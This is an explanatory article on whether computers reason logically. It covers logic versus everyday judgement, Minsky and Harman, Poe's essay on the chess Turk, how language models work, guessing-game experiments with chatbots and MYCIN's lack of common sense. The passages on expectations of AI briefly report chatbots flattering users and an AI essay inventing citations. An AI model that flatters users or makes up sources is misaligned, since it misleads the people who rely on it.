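# Are computers logical? How AI systems and people differ in reasoning and judgement

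## What "logical" means, in logic and in everyday speech

The word "logical" has a technical sense and an everyday one. In logic, the study of what follows from what, it concerns the form of arguments and whether statements can be true together. In ordinary speech, a logical person is level-headed, sees what matters and does the sensible thing. Working by exact rules does not guarantee that a computer reasons without mistakes, and reasoning without mistakes does not guarantee sensible answers, but people usually assume both when they call computers logical in both senses at once. Some artificial intelligence (AI) programs have followed correct rules exactly and missed what any adult would notice. Others have given sound practical advice and then made a mistake in an elementary deduction. People fail in both ways too, so a comparison between machines and people needs separate words for the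 two senses.

### Valid, consistent, coherent, sensible

An argument is *valid* if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true, whatever the argument is about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* gives an example about university fees: if a university charges high fees, only the rich will enrol; it does charge high fees; therefore only the rich will enrol. The first premise may be false, because scholarships bring in poorer students, but the argument is still valid, since validity concerns only the step from premises to conclusion. An argument about tides and harbours with the same pattern, "if p then q; p; therefore q", would also be valid. One can show that an argument is invalid by describing a single situation in which its premises are true and its conclusion is false.

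A set of statements is *consistent* if all its members can be true together. *The Normative Status of Logic*, another entry in the same encyclopedia, gives the example of someone looking for Ann who knows that she is either at the museum or at a concert. If he learns that she is not at the museum, he can validly conclude that she is at the concert. If he still believes that she is at one of the two places but disbelieves each possibility individually, his beliefs are inconsistent. Consistency is a weak requirement, since someone can believe that Ann is on the moon and still be consistent, as long as he believes nothing that conflicts with it.

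*Coherent* applies to choices, preferences and probabilities that fit together. Suppose a woman prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea. She would always rather have a different drink from the one she holds, so a trader could charge her a penny for each swap until she had her first drink back and three pennies fewer. Probabilities can also fail to fit together, as when a forecaster gives rain tomorrow a 70% chance and a dry day 50%. Coherence, too, requires only this fit, so a person who consistently ranks sour milk above everything else has coherent preferences.

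The everyday sense of "logical" is *sensible judgement*, which means noticing what matters in a situation and acting to serve the purpose at hand. Suppose a woman locked out of her house rings a neighbour and asks whether he has the spare key. If he truthfully says "yes" and hangs up, he hasn't helped her. To do better, he needs common sense, the unstated knowledge of ordinary life that people take for granted in one another. Nobody has an exact test for sensible judgement like the one logicians have for validity, and reasonable people may disagree about whether an act shows it.

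A system can be logical in the logician's sense without being logical in the everyday sense. In *Must Machines Be Logical?*, a section of *The Society of Mind*, Marvin Minsky (1986), one of the founders of AI research, lists examples of what a logical system without a goal would produce: "A implies A", "P or not P", "If 4 is 5, then pigs can fly". If P is "it is raining", the second statement becomes "either it is raining or it is not", which is always true but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. The third is true because, in standard logic, an "if" statement is false only when its first half is true and its second half is false, and 4 is never 5. Such a system would never run out of statements, since "P or Q" follows from P, and "P or Q or R" follows from that. A program could go on like this forever, with every step valid, and never produce a result anyone wanted.

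An inference can also be reasonable without being deductively valid. Suppose every swan a person has seen was white, and they conclude that Smoothy, another swan, is white too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this inference is not deductively valid, because Smoothy may be a black swan. It can still be a good guess. Much of what people praise as logical in daily life is of this kind. A shopkeeper who finds the back door open in the morning is sensible to check the till right away, even though an open door does not entail a theft.

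### What logic leaves open

The American philosopher Gilbert Harman spent much of his career arguing that logic is different from reasoning. *Logic and Reasoning* (Harman 1984) defines reasoning as a procedure for changing one's view, by removing beliefs as well as adding them. Logic is about implication, which is a relation between statements. The pattern "p; if p then q; therefore q", which logicians call modus ponens, is not about belief, so it does not require a person who believes the two premises to go on to believe q. On Harman's view, then, we cannot reunite the senses of "logical" by treating logic as a set of instructions for thinking and sensible people as those who follow them.

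Suppose a man believes that a restaurant is open if its lights are on, and he sees that the lights are on. It follows that the restaurant is open, but he finds the door locked, with a "closed" sign on it. Logic shows that the rule about lights, the lights being on and the restaurant being closed cannot all be true, but it doesn't show which of them he should give up. Most people would give up the rule, because they know that a closed restaurant may have its lights on for the cleaners.

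Harman's other reasons are about the limits of a finite mind. Any belief implies infinitely many others, nearly all of them trivial, and it would be irrational to fill one's memory with them. Even the rule "avoid inconsistency" has exceptions. Someone who discovers a contradiction among her beliefs may lack the time or ability to find the best repair, and Harman thinks she should sometimes live with it and keep it isolated. He adds that a sensible person who knows she is fallible ought to believe that at least one of her beliefs is false. It is then rational for her to hold inconsistent beliefs, since they cannot all be true together.

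If a person holds 100 independent beliefs, each with a 99% chance of being true, the probability that all 100 are true is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. The statement that all 100 are true follows validly from the beliefs taken together, so valid reasoning from beliefs that are each very likely true can lead to a conclusion that is probably false. Harman argues that finite creatures can track probabilities instead of simply believing things only in special cases, because the memory and computation required grow exponentially. Assigning a probability to every combination of 30 yes-or-no statements takes over a billion numbers.

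Harman separates this reasoning about what to believe from practical reasoning, which is about what to intend to do. The gap is even wider in practical reasoning, because the right act depends on what somebody wants. For example, "The restaurant is closed" does not imply "walk on to the next one".

Harman was less sure of this than summaries of him suggest. He admitted to a feeling, "perhaps irrationally", that logic must have something special to do with reasoning, and he described his own attempt to say what as a failure. Philosophers replying to him look for what John MacFarlane named a bridge principle, a general rule that derives demands on a reasoner from facts about logic. Florian Steinberger's *Consequence and Normative Guidance* argues that such principles can meet Harman's challenge. *Another way logic might be normative* (Evershed, 2021) argues that principles built on invalid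 arguments can meet it, but that those built on valid arguments have not yet done so. A typical candidate forbids a person to believe the premises of a valid argument without believing its conclusion. This would constrain the man at the restaurant door, but he could obey it by either accepting the conclusion or dropping a premise, and the principle does not determine which he should do.

### Exact parts, inexact wholes

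Harman's point applies to any reasoner, while Minsky's is about machines. He argued that a machine can work by rules and still reason illogically, since there is "nothing to prevent us from using logical language to describe illogical reasoning". This contradicts an old argument that machines, because they must work by rules, would have to think with perfect logic if they could think at all. Minsky compared that mistake to confusing an agent, his term for a simple part of a mind, with an agency, which is what a group of such parts accomplishes together. An engineer who can explain in logical terms how each part works is apt to expect the whole to behave just as neatly.

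A three-line program can take two statements, "if p then q" and "q", and print "p". Given "if it rained, the street is wet" and "the street is wet", it prints "it rained", though a street-cleaning lorry may have wet it. The inference is invalid, a fallacy logicians call affirming the consequent, and the program makes it every time. Yet the processor executes each instruction correctly, and an engineer could write a complete and consistent account of the program without finding a fault in any part of it.

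That is enough to show that exact parts don't guarantee a logical whole. It is not evidence that machines tend to be illogical, since a pocket calculator also has exact parts and its answers are correct to the last digit on the display. Finding out whether a system is logical therefore requires examining that particular system.

Minsky also doubted that people often use logic to solve problems or get new ideas. He thought they find ideas in other ways, then use logic to clean them up and persuade others. In a method that generates candidate solutions and then tests them, logic can only do the testing. He compared it to grammar, which speakers can use to check whether a sentence is properly formed but not to decide which sentence to make. This view is plausible and close to Harman's, but it is based on informal observation rather than experiments.

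### Poe and the chess player

Minsky's example of the old mistake is Edgar Allan Poe. By Minsky's account, Poe declared a chess-playing machine a fraud because it sometimes lost, reasoning that a real machine would be perfectly logical and so would never err. The chess player was the Turk, a figure in Turkish dress seated at a large cabinet, which Wolfgang von Kempelen built in 1769 and Johann Maelzel later exhibited across the United States. Poe saw it in Richmond and published "Maelzel's Chess-Player" in the *Southern Literary Messenger* in April 1836. His argument in the essay differs somewhat from Minsky's account of it.

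In the third of his seventeen numbered observations, Poe wrote that the Turk does not always win, whereas a "pure machine" would. He argued that once an inventor has found the principle by which a machine can play chess, extending that principle would let it win a game, and extending it further would let it win all games. If the Turk were a machine, then, its inventor must have chosen to leave it unfinished, which Poe found absurd. His argument relies on how far a mechanism can be perfected and on an inventor's motives, not on machines being logical, and the word "logical" does not occur in the passage.

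Poe's argument shows the difference between validity and truth. If the Turk were a pure machine, it would always win; it does not always win; therefore it is not a pure machine. The argument is valid, and its conclusion is true, since a man sat inside. According to *April 1836 (Notes)* (Pollin, 1997), the notes in a scholarly edition of the essay, the operator in Maelzel's American years was an Alsatian chess player named Schlumberger, who, contrary to what Poe thought, never climbed up into the figure. But the first premise is false, because chess programs often lose. Taken literally, it cannot be true even in principle, because two such machines could play each other. Poe held that making a machine win every game is no harder in principle than making it win one. He left out the extra calculation required, and the possibility of a machine that goes only part of the way and plays moderately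 well.

Minsky's version fits a different part of the essay better. *April 1836 (Texts)* (Pollin, 1997) reprints the opening pages, where Poe compared the Turk with the calculating engine of the English mathematician Charles Babbage. He argued that a machine can do arithmetic because each step follows inevitably from the data, but that only a mind could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the one before and the opponent's will is unpredictable. Here Poe does use the way a mechanism works inside to infer how its behaviour must look from outside. He missed that a fixed procedure can take the opponent's move as fresh data and compute a reply. The opening argument is also hard to reconcile with his later certainty that a machine would play chess perfectly, because it implies that no machine could play at all.

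The Library of America (2018), in a note on the Turk's place in literary history, reads Poe's essay much as Minsky does, as too confident that "logic-based technologies" are invincible. "Regular" may be a better word than "logical" for what Poe expected of a machine. His first observation is that the Turk's moves do not come at even intervals, though a machine's easily could.

### "Cold and logical"

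The chess champion Garry Kasparov had the same expectation in 1989, when he told an interviewer that no machine would ever beat him. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, retells the story. In February 1996, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue offered Kasparov a pawn for no immediate gain that he could see. He called it "a wonderful and extremely human move", one he had thought a computer would never make. He won that match but lost the rematch in 1997.

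Deep Blue searched an enormous number of continuations and scored the results with a fairly simple formula. It had no passion for chess and no learned feel for a position. The search produced strong moves that a person would call logical and others that a person would call inspired, without distinguishing between them. So even a program of the old type, whose makers wrote and understood every line, doesn't have to seem "logical" to its opponent. Kasparov was one man with strong opinions, but experimenters have since used a number-guessing game to measure what people in general expect of a machine opponent.

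Yudkowsky and Soares answer the title question of *Won't AIs inevitably be cold and logical*, another of the supplements, with a flat no. They write that running on a computer does not give an AI's thinking the qualities people associate with computers, any more than human thinking has the qualities of chemistry and neurotransmitters. This is Minsky's argument again, with the brain added as a second example of a whole unlike its parts. It removes a bad reason for expecting cold logic but makes no prediction of its own. Their comparisons with aeroplanes and robot arms show that different means can do the same work, but are little help in predicting what any particular AI will be like. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, and they warn equally against assuming that an AI is humanlike. Their advice to look at how a system is made and how it behaves is sound whatever one thinks of their forecast.

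### Written rules and learned numbers

In a *rule-based system*, people write knowledge down as explicit if-then rules or logical statements, and the program applies them. Anyone can read the rules to see why the program reached a conclusion. But the program lacks whatever people didn't think to write down, which includes most common sense, as the medical program MYCIN showed in the 1970s.

A *learned system* gets its behaviour from training. It contains a very large set of numbers, called weights, which start out more or less random. The training program feeds in an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this a huge number of times. Nobody has written a rule about swans, and it isn't possible to find one by reading the weights.

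A *language model* is a learned system that produces text piece by piece. The pieces, called tokens, are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a score $z_i$ for each token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

During the first and longest stage of training, the text comes from books, websites and other human writing. The penalty for each token is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next in the text. If $p$ was 0.5, the penalty is about 0.7; if it was 0.01, the penalty is about 4.6. To keep penalties low across so much text, a model has to learn grammar, facts and many patterns of argument. It also learns bad arguments, because people write those too. Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers and with a *reward*, a score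 that training pushes the system to increase. The reward may come from people's ratings or from an automatic check of the answer.

When someone puts a question to the finished model, a program draws the next token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. The temperature, $T$, controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1, then at 0.5 they have about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Because the draw is random, the same question can get different answers, which may contradict each other. Lowering the temperature makes the output vary less but does not make it valid, since the likeliest continuation of an argument may still be wrong.

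Many models now write a *chain of thought*, intermediate text that comes before the final answer. Asked for 17 × 24, a model may write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, and then give 408. This often helps because the model does a limited amount of computation for each token, and the text it has already written becomes part of its input for the next one. The program that draws the tokens does not check that one line follows from another, even though the result resembles a proof. Where training rewards only the final answer, a text that reaches the right answer despite a faulty step earns as much reward as a flawless one.

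The hardware does billions of multiplications and additions for each token, all of them correct up to a fixed rounding rule. But these operate on the model's weights and on the numbers that represent tokens inside the model, which is different from multiplying 17 by 24. The model receives "17" and "24" as pieces of text, and its answer is another piece of text that received a high probability. If training has left a weak model with the wrong answer, "418", as the most likely one, faultless hardware will produce 418 as reliably as the three-line program produces its fallacy.

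In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) remarked that a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away at once by being slow and inaccurate at arithmetic. The machines Turing had in mind were faster and more accurate at arithmetic than people, as calculators still are. A language model can be as accurate as a calculator if its developers let it write and run a short program, because the hardware then does the multiplication. But the model still has to work out from the question which numbers to multiply, and it can get that wrong.

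## A number-guessing game: what people expect of a machine opponent

The opinions of Poe and Kasparov are weak evidence of what most people expect from a machine. Two economists at the University of Edinburgh looked for better evidence in a laboratory, with money at stake. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, had 72 students play a guessing game in April 2024, first against one another and then against two chatbots, OpenAI's ChatGPT 3.5 and Anthropic's Claude 2. ("LLM" is short for large language model, the kind of system behind both chatbots.)

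Each of three players picks a whole number from 0 to 100 without seeing the others' picks. The target is two-thirds of the average of the three numbers, and whoever is closest to it wins £3. Players who tie share the prize. If the picks are 20, 40 and 60, the average is 40 and the target is about 26.7, so the player who picked 20 wins.

### Why perfectly rational players choose zero

The average cannot be more than 100, so the target cannot be more than 66⅔. A number above 66 never does better than 66 itself, so a perfectly rational player rules those numbers out. If all three players are rational, nobody goes above 66, and the target cannot exceed 44. A player who knows that the others are rational can therefore rule out everything above 44. If all three do this, the target cannot exceed 29⅓, and a player who knows that the others have got this far will go no higher than 29. If the limit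 is rounded down each time, it falls from 100 to 66, 44, 29, 19, 12, 8, 5, 3, 2, 1 and, after eleven steps, 0.

Economists call zero the Nash equilibrium of this game, meaning that if everyone chooses it, nobody can gain by changing only their own number. No other shared number has this property. If all three players choose 25, each gets £1, but a player who drops to 24 wins the full £3.

The argument is valid, but it assumes that all the players are rational, know that the others are, know that the others know it, and so on through the eleven steps. That assumption is usually false of real people, so zero can lose against them. If three players choose 0, 20 and 40, the average is 20 and the target is 13.3, so the player who chose 20 wins. (With only two players, zero is safe because two-thirds of the average is always closer to the lower number.) A sensible player therefore tries to predict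 the others' numbers, and may have good reason to choose differently against different opponents.

Economists often describe players by how many steps of reasoning they take. Someone who expects the others to guess at random expects an average of 50 and chooses 33. Someone who expects the others to choose 33 chooses 22, and someone who goes one step further chooses 15. Most people stop after one or two steps, and some take none. *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (2026) replicates an earlier experiment in which researchers used players' messages to their team-mates to see how they were thinking. The earlier researchers classed about a fifth of the players as not reasoning strategically at all.

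### Lower numbers against the chatbots

The students' average choice was 29 against people and 23 against the chatbots. If the type of opponent made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance about four times in a thousand (p = 0.004). Half the students chose lower numbers against the chatbots, by 18 points on average, while 38% chose higher ones, by about 7. Much of the gap came from students who chose zero, which three did against people and eleven did against the chatbots. Without the zeros, the averages are 30.5 and 27.2.

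Barak and Costa-Gomes asked the students to explain their choices. Of the eleven who chose zero against the chatbots, six expected the chatbots to reason their way to zero too, for example because they would know similar puzzles. Minsky blamed this kind of expectation on confusing a machine's exact parts with the whole, but these students gave more specific reasons. Another four expected the chatbots to cooperate by choosing zero so that all three players could share the prize. That is strange, because the players have nothing to gain by cooperating. The prize is £3 however they play, and any shared number would split it three ways.

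The order of play weakens the result, as Barak and Costa-Gomes acknowledge. The students played every game against people before the game against the chatbots, so they may have chosen lower numbers against the chatbots only because they had thought about the game for longer. In three of the four sessions they had practised on other versions before playing this one against people, but in the fourth it was their first game. Without the fourth session, the gap shrinks from 6 points to 4.1 and could easily be chance (p = 0.153). The share choosing zero still rises from 5.6% to 16.7%, though this is borderline (p = 0.066).

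Barak and Costa-Gomes also conclude that the students who reasoned best about strategy were most likely to choose zero against the chatbots. They identified these students with three tests, one of which was choosing zero in a two-player game. Twelve students passed all three, but the statistical comparison lists 17 in this group, so the finding is best treated as tentative.

### Two answers of 50

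The experimenters had put the same problem to both chatbots in February 2024, and each chose 50. Their explanations sounded strategic, but neither got past the first step of the argument for zero. Claude 2 calculated that the target could not be higher than about 67, then settled on 50 as a balance between too high and too low. But 50 would be the target only if the average were 75. ChatGPT 3.5 mentioned the "centipede game", which is a different game, and chose 50 because it would be close to the average, leaving out that the target was two-thirds of the average.

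The students who expected the chatbots to choose zero were therefore wrong, but the mistake cost them nothing. Suppose a student chooses $g$ and both chatbots choose 50. The target is then

$$t = \frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{g+100}{3} = \frac{2(g+100)}{9}$$

If $g$ is below 50, the student wins whenever the target is below the halfway point between $g$ and 50. Subtracting the target from the halfway point gives

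$$\frac{g+50}{2} - \frac{2(g+100)}{9} = \frac{5g+50}{18}$$

which is positive for every possible $g$. So any number below 50 wins the full £3. A student who chose zero, for instance, was 22.2 away from the target, while the chatbots were 27.8 away. The four students who hoped to share the prize with the chatbots won all of it.

The same calculation works for any number $x$ that both opponents choose, with a difference of $(5g+x)/18$. A student who thought that both chatbots would give the same answer could safely choose zero without knowing what it would be. Zero is as good a reply to two 50s as to two 3s, so a student's number is only a loose measure of what the student expected. The evidence that students expected the chatbots to be rational comes mostly from the students' explanations, which Barak and Costa-Gomes analyse only for the eleven who chose zero. Choosing zero would have cost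 a student money if the chatbots had chosen different numbers, such as 10 and 50, because zero loses to 10.

### How later models play

The students' expectation fits many newer models much better. Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, had 28 models play the game 50 times each against three kinds of imagined opponent: humans, other AI models, and AI models "like you". GPT-3.5's median answer was still 50 against all three. But 21 of the models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, changed their answers to suit the opponent, and their typical median was 20 against humans and 0 against AI models. If people choose 29 on average, as the Edinburgh students did, the target in a large group is about 19, so 20 is a very good answer. One small model, GPT-4.1 nano, typically chose 0, the textbook solution, even against humans, who were unlikely to play that way.

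Kim interprets the results as a sign of self-awareness, because the 21 models guessed slightly lower still when the opponents were described as "like you". This small effect is weak support for that conclusion, since the typical median was 0 with or without those words. Training data could explain the results more simply. Published writing on this game describes both what rational players do and how far ordinary people fall short of it. A model trained on that writing could associate "AI" with rational play and "humans" with falling short, without representing anything about itself.

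It is harder to say whether people are right to expect cooperation, because models differ so much. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 38 games. In the guessing game, models from different developers reasoned to fairly similar depths. Affonso measured cooperation with games such as the prisoner's dilemma. In his version, two players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, but if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time and GPT-5 Nano 1.5%. In the last of ten rounds, when the other player can no longer retaliate, Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time, and Gemini 3 Pro never did.

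*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* reports that some leading models can play more strategically than people in repeated rock-paper-scissors against opponents with fixed, exploitable habits.

### Expecting an AI to choose as people do

A second experiment with the guessing game seems to contradict the first. For *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) recruited 300 people in the United States online in January 2025. The participants first made their own choices in nine economic problems, with earnings that depended on their choices. They then predicted the average choice of an AI chatbot acting on behalf of a busy human user, and earned a bonus for each prediction within 10% of the right answer. The chatbot was OpenAI's GPT-4o, though the experimenters did not tell the participants this. GPT-4o had to give its choice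 immediately, without a chain of thought.

| Problem | People's own average | Their prediction for GPT-4o | GPT-4o's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess two-thirds of the average (0 to 100) | 50.65 | 48.57 | 24.13 |
| Give away some of 100 tokens | 27.27 | 31.68 | 48.94 |
| Bet some of 100 tokens, with a 35% chance of tripling the bet | 31.99 | 36.48 | 11.77 |
| Cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |

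In all nine problems, the average prediction of GPT-4o's choice was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. In the guessing game, it was only about 8% of the way from the human average to GPT-4o's. In the betting problem, people expected GPT-4o to bet slightly more boldly than they did, but it bet far more cautiously. Participants who used AI more frequently predicted its choices no better than the others did.

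He and colleagues separate two tendencies in these predictions. People expect an AI to choose much as people in general do (anthropomorphic projection) and much as they themselves do (self-projection). In the guessing game, participants whose own number was 10 points higher predicted a number about 4 points higher for GPT-4o. In September 2025 the researchers repeated the experiment with 300 new people, who predicted other participants' choices instead, and found about as much self-projection. The new group's average prediction for others' guesses was 48.54, almost exactly the first group's 48.57 for GPT-4o.

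That last comparison is the hardest to reconcile with the Edinburgh study. The students chose lower numbers against chatbots than against people, which suggests that they expected chatbots to choose lower numbers, while the online participants expected almost the same number from both. But the tasks differed. The students had to beat two chatbots and weren't asked to predict a chatbot's number. The online participants explicitly predicted what an assistant would choose for a human user in a game against people. An AI asked to stand in for a person might reasonably choose more as a person would.

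The two groups also understood the game differently. The students came mostly from quantitative subjects, and their guesses averaged 29 when they played against people. The online participants averaged 50.65, roughly what random guessing produces, so many of them probably had not taken the first step in the reasoning. People who haven't noticed that the reasoning leads to zero have no reason to expect a machine to choose zero, but a student who has noticed may well assume that a machine would reason the same way, which would be another case of self-projection. Self-projection cannot be the whole explanation, because people project onto other people just as strongly, yet the students treated people and chatbots differently.

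The average in the Edinburgh study also depended heavily on a minority. Out of 72 students, eight more chose zero against the chatbots than against people. The online participants could have included a similar minority without their average moving much. The two findings are therefore compatible if most people expect an AI to choose roughly as people do, and some, who can see the mathematical solution, expect the AI to find it. Neither experiment tested this directly, which would require asking the same people to predict both kinds of opponent in the same game.

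Some students overestimated the chatbots, expecting them to work through the full argument for zero when they could not manage its second step. The online participants, by contrast, underestimated the model. They expected it to guess near 50, but its guesses averaged 24, which was closer to the target of about 34 than their own average was.

### Judging a model by a few answers

In an experiment that He and colleagues summarise, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) found that people also judge language models' abilities by their own sense of what is difficult, even though it does not fit the models. That sense usually works for judging other people. Somebody who can solve an equation, for example, can almost certainly add, because people learn addition first.

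Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people generalise from one answer to another. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements, with questions from 79 kinds of task. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. When they did, the changes were regular enough for a computer program to predict from the wording of the questions.

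These generalisations can make a better model worse to use. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and a better one that can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user who sees the second model solve a multivariable problem will probably trust it with all three kinds of question. If the user asks equal numbers of each, the model gets a third of them wrong. A user of the first model asks it only arithmetic questions and sees no errors.

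The researchers tested real models of the time and found that larger ones fitted people's expectations better when mistakes did little harm. When mistakes did a lot of harm, the larger models could do worse on the questions people chose to give them, because a short exchange had left people overconfident. Those models are now old, but the problem remains wherever a model's ability is uneven, or "jagged", in ways that a person's is not.

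### Expecting objective answers

People do seem to expect a different kind of help from an AI. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear. In one part of the study, they showed people personal questions, such as forum posts whose writers ask whether they were in the wrong. One group imagined putting each question to an AI system and said what kind of support they would mainly expect. The other group said what kind of support the person asking was mainly seeking. Both groups could choose between objective information, reassurance and emotional comfort.

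For the forum posts, people chose reassurance or comfort 68% of the time when they thought of a human conversation and 54% when they thought of an AI. For questions the researchers wrote to hint at a wish for reassurance, the figures were 94% and 58%. Some of the difference may come from the wording, since one group reported what they would expect to get and the other what somebody else wanted. Even with an AI in mind, more than half of the answers were reassurance or comfort, so these participants hardly thought of AI as a purely logical adviser, though they did expect it to be more objective than a person.

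This expectation can do more harm than the students' mistake about the guessing game. Chatbots often flatter their users. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier research in which flattery from an AI had a worse influence on people who thought AI was objective.

People's existing beliefs about AI may also affect how logical its writing seems to them. In *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing*, Cun, Ren and colleagues (2025) asked readers to rate the reasoning in two texts on the same topic, one by a person and one by an AI, without saying which was which. About nine in ten readers recognised the AI's text, and those with a low opinion of AI reasoning tended to rate it lower. This is weak evidence of bias, because the study used a single pair of texts and some readers may have formed their opinion of AI reasoning from the AI's text itself. Some readers who preferred the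 AI's text praised it for citing research, but the AI had made up those citations.

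## MYCIN: correct rules without common sense

The idea that machines are logical fits rule-based systems better than chatbots. Researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN, one of the best-known rule-based systems, in the 1970s to advise doctors on bacterial infections of the blood, and later on meningitis, an inflammation of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. Doctors often have to treat these illnesses before the laboratory has identified the cause, so they need drugs that cover every likely cause without giving the patient more than necessary.

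A doctor using MYCIN answered its questions about the patient's age, sex, symptoms and test results by typing single words or standard phrases. The program then recommended a course of antibiotics. It could display its reasons on request, so that the doctor could decide whether to follow the advice.

### Rules, chains and certainty

Each rule joined one or more conditions to a conclusion. An invented example is "if the patient has meningitis, and the headaches began at least a week before admission, then there is some evidence (0.4) that the cause is tuberculosis".

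MYCIN worked backwards from the question it had to answer, a method called backward chaining. To find out whether tuberculosis was a likely cause, it collected the rules that had tuberculosis as their conclusion and checked their conditions. If a condition was the conclusion of other rules, MYCIN checked those rules next. If no rule could settle whether the condition held, it asked the doctor. Its only form of inference was modus ponens, the pattern used in the argument about university fees.

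The developers also had to write down things that nobody would bother to tell a doctor. *Major Lessons from This Work*, their retrospective account, includes the rule that a male patient is not pregnant. The program applied this rule as soon as the doctor typed "male". Otherwise it might have checked several other conditions of a rule about pregnant patients before reaching the one that excluded him. The developers wrote that such rules helped them avoid "the appearance of stupidity".

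The 0.4 in the example is a certainty factor, which measures how much a piece of evidence strengthens a conclusion. For evidence $e$ in favour of a hypothesis $h$, it was roughly

$$CF = \frac{P(h \mid e) - P(h)}{1 - P(h)}$$

where $P(h)$ is the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence and $P(h \mid e)$ the probability after it. Evidence that raises a probability from 20% to 60% covers half the distance to certainty, so its factor is 0.5. When two rules supported the same conclusion with factors $c_1$ and $c_2$, MYCIN combined them as $c_1 + c_2(1 - c_1)$. Two factors of 0.5 made 0.75, while two of 0.1 made 0.19. That was just below 0.2, the level a conclusion had to reach before the program would pursue it.

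Certainty factors resemble probabilities but do not follow the same rules. The formula for combining them treats every rule as separate evidence, so ten rules with a factor of 0.4 produce a total above 0.99 even if they all depend on the same symptom. The experts who chose the numbers also considered how dangerous it would be to leave an infection untreated. The developers later conceded that their attempt to justify the scheme with probability theory was flawed. The scheme still worked, partly because the advice did not depend on precise values, and four or five levels of strength were enough.

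### Against the specialists

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) tested the program on ten difficult cases of meningitis, which a physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods picked from hospital records. Each case had ten prescriptions, which came from MYCIN, five infectious-disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, three less experienced prescribers and the doctors who had originally treated the patient. Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all the prescriptions, without knowing who had written them or that one prescriber was a program.

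The judges found MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable in 65% of their ratings, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for the Stanford faculty, 57.5% for the original doctors, and 30% for a medical student. Neither MYCIN nor the original doctors ever left out a drug for a treatable infection that the patient turned out to have, but the doctors often prescribed more drugs than the patient needed.

Ten cases are too few to show that MYCIN was better than the best specialist, who had only two fewer acceptable ratings out of 80. The judges also disagreed. In one case, four would have prescribed penicillin alone, as MYCIN did, while the other four wanted a second drug and rated MYCIN's choice unacceptable. But the results are good evidence that the program could choose drugs for meningitis about as well as specialists. Yu and colleagues attribute this partly to thoroughness, since a program that has information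 about a rare disease always considers it.

Before MYCIN ran, however, people had already established that each patient had meningitis and summarised the relevant facts. The evaluation therefore tested the program's choice of drugs, but not whether it could detect that a patient needed something other than a drug. The developers had intended to try MYCIN on hospital wards but never did, and they stopped work on its medical knowledge in 1978.

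### The cholera patient

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, thought logic was the right way to build intelligent machines. But in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, McCarthy (1984) used MYCIN to illustrate what programs like it lacked. If a doctor entered into MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in his intestines, it would recommend two weeks of tetracycline, an antibiotic, and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die of cholera long before the two weeks were over.

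Cholera kills by draining the body of fluid through diarrhoea, so the patient urgently needs that fluid replaced. MYCIN could not have worked this out from its rules. Its variables could stand for bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not for illness or death. Although it asked many questions about a patient, it had no general representation of patients and could not compare one with another.

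MYCIN also had no representation of the passing of time. As McCarthy explains in *Common Sense Knowledge*, another part of the same lecture, its rules went directly from facts about the patient to a treatment, without predicting what the treatment would do. A doctor could not ask MYCIN what would happen if she gave the patient penicillin. In the cholera case, the antibiotic gradually kills the bacteria while the patient loses fluid. McCarthy called finding a convenient way to represent such simultaneous events a major unsolved problem of AI.

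The example is a little unfair to MYCIN, because its developers had built it for other infections. McCarthy complained that the program could not detect when a case was outside its competence. It did reject the names of bacteria it had no information about, replying "unrecognized response". This kept it from advising doctors on unknown bacteria, but it could still give them incomplete advice about a familiar one.

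McCarthy expected the doctor to notice the omission. He wrote that MYCIN did "reasonably well without common sense", provided its user had some. After the lecture, an audience member suggested that at least two of the program, the doctor and the patient need common sense to keep the patient safe. McCarthy replied that it wasn't clear whether MYCIN needed any, because the doctor was supposed to supply it. His *What is common sense and what programs need it* (1983) had made the more general point that, until programs have common sense, a person must judge whether a program is usable in a given situation.

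### Why more rules are not enough

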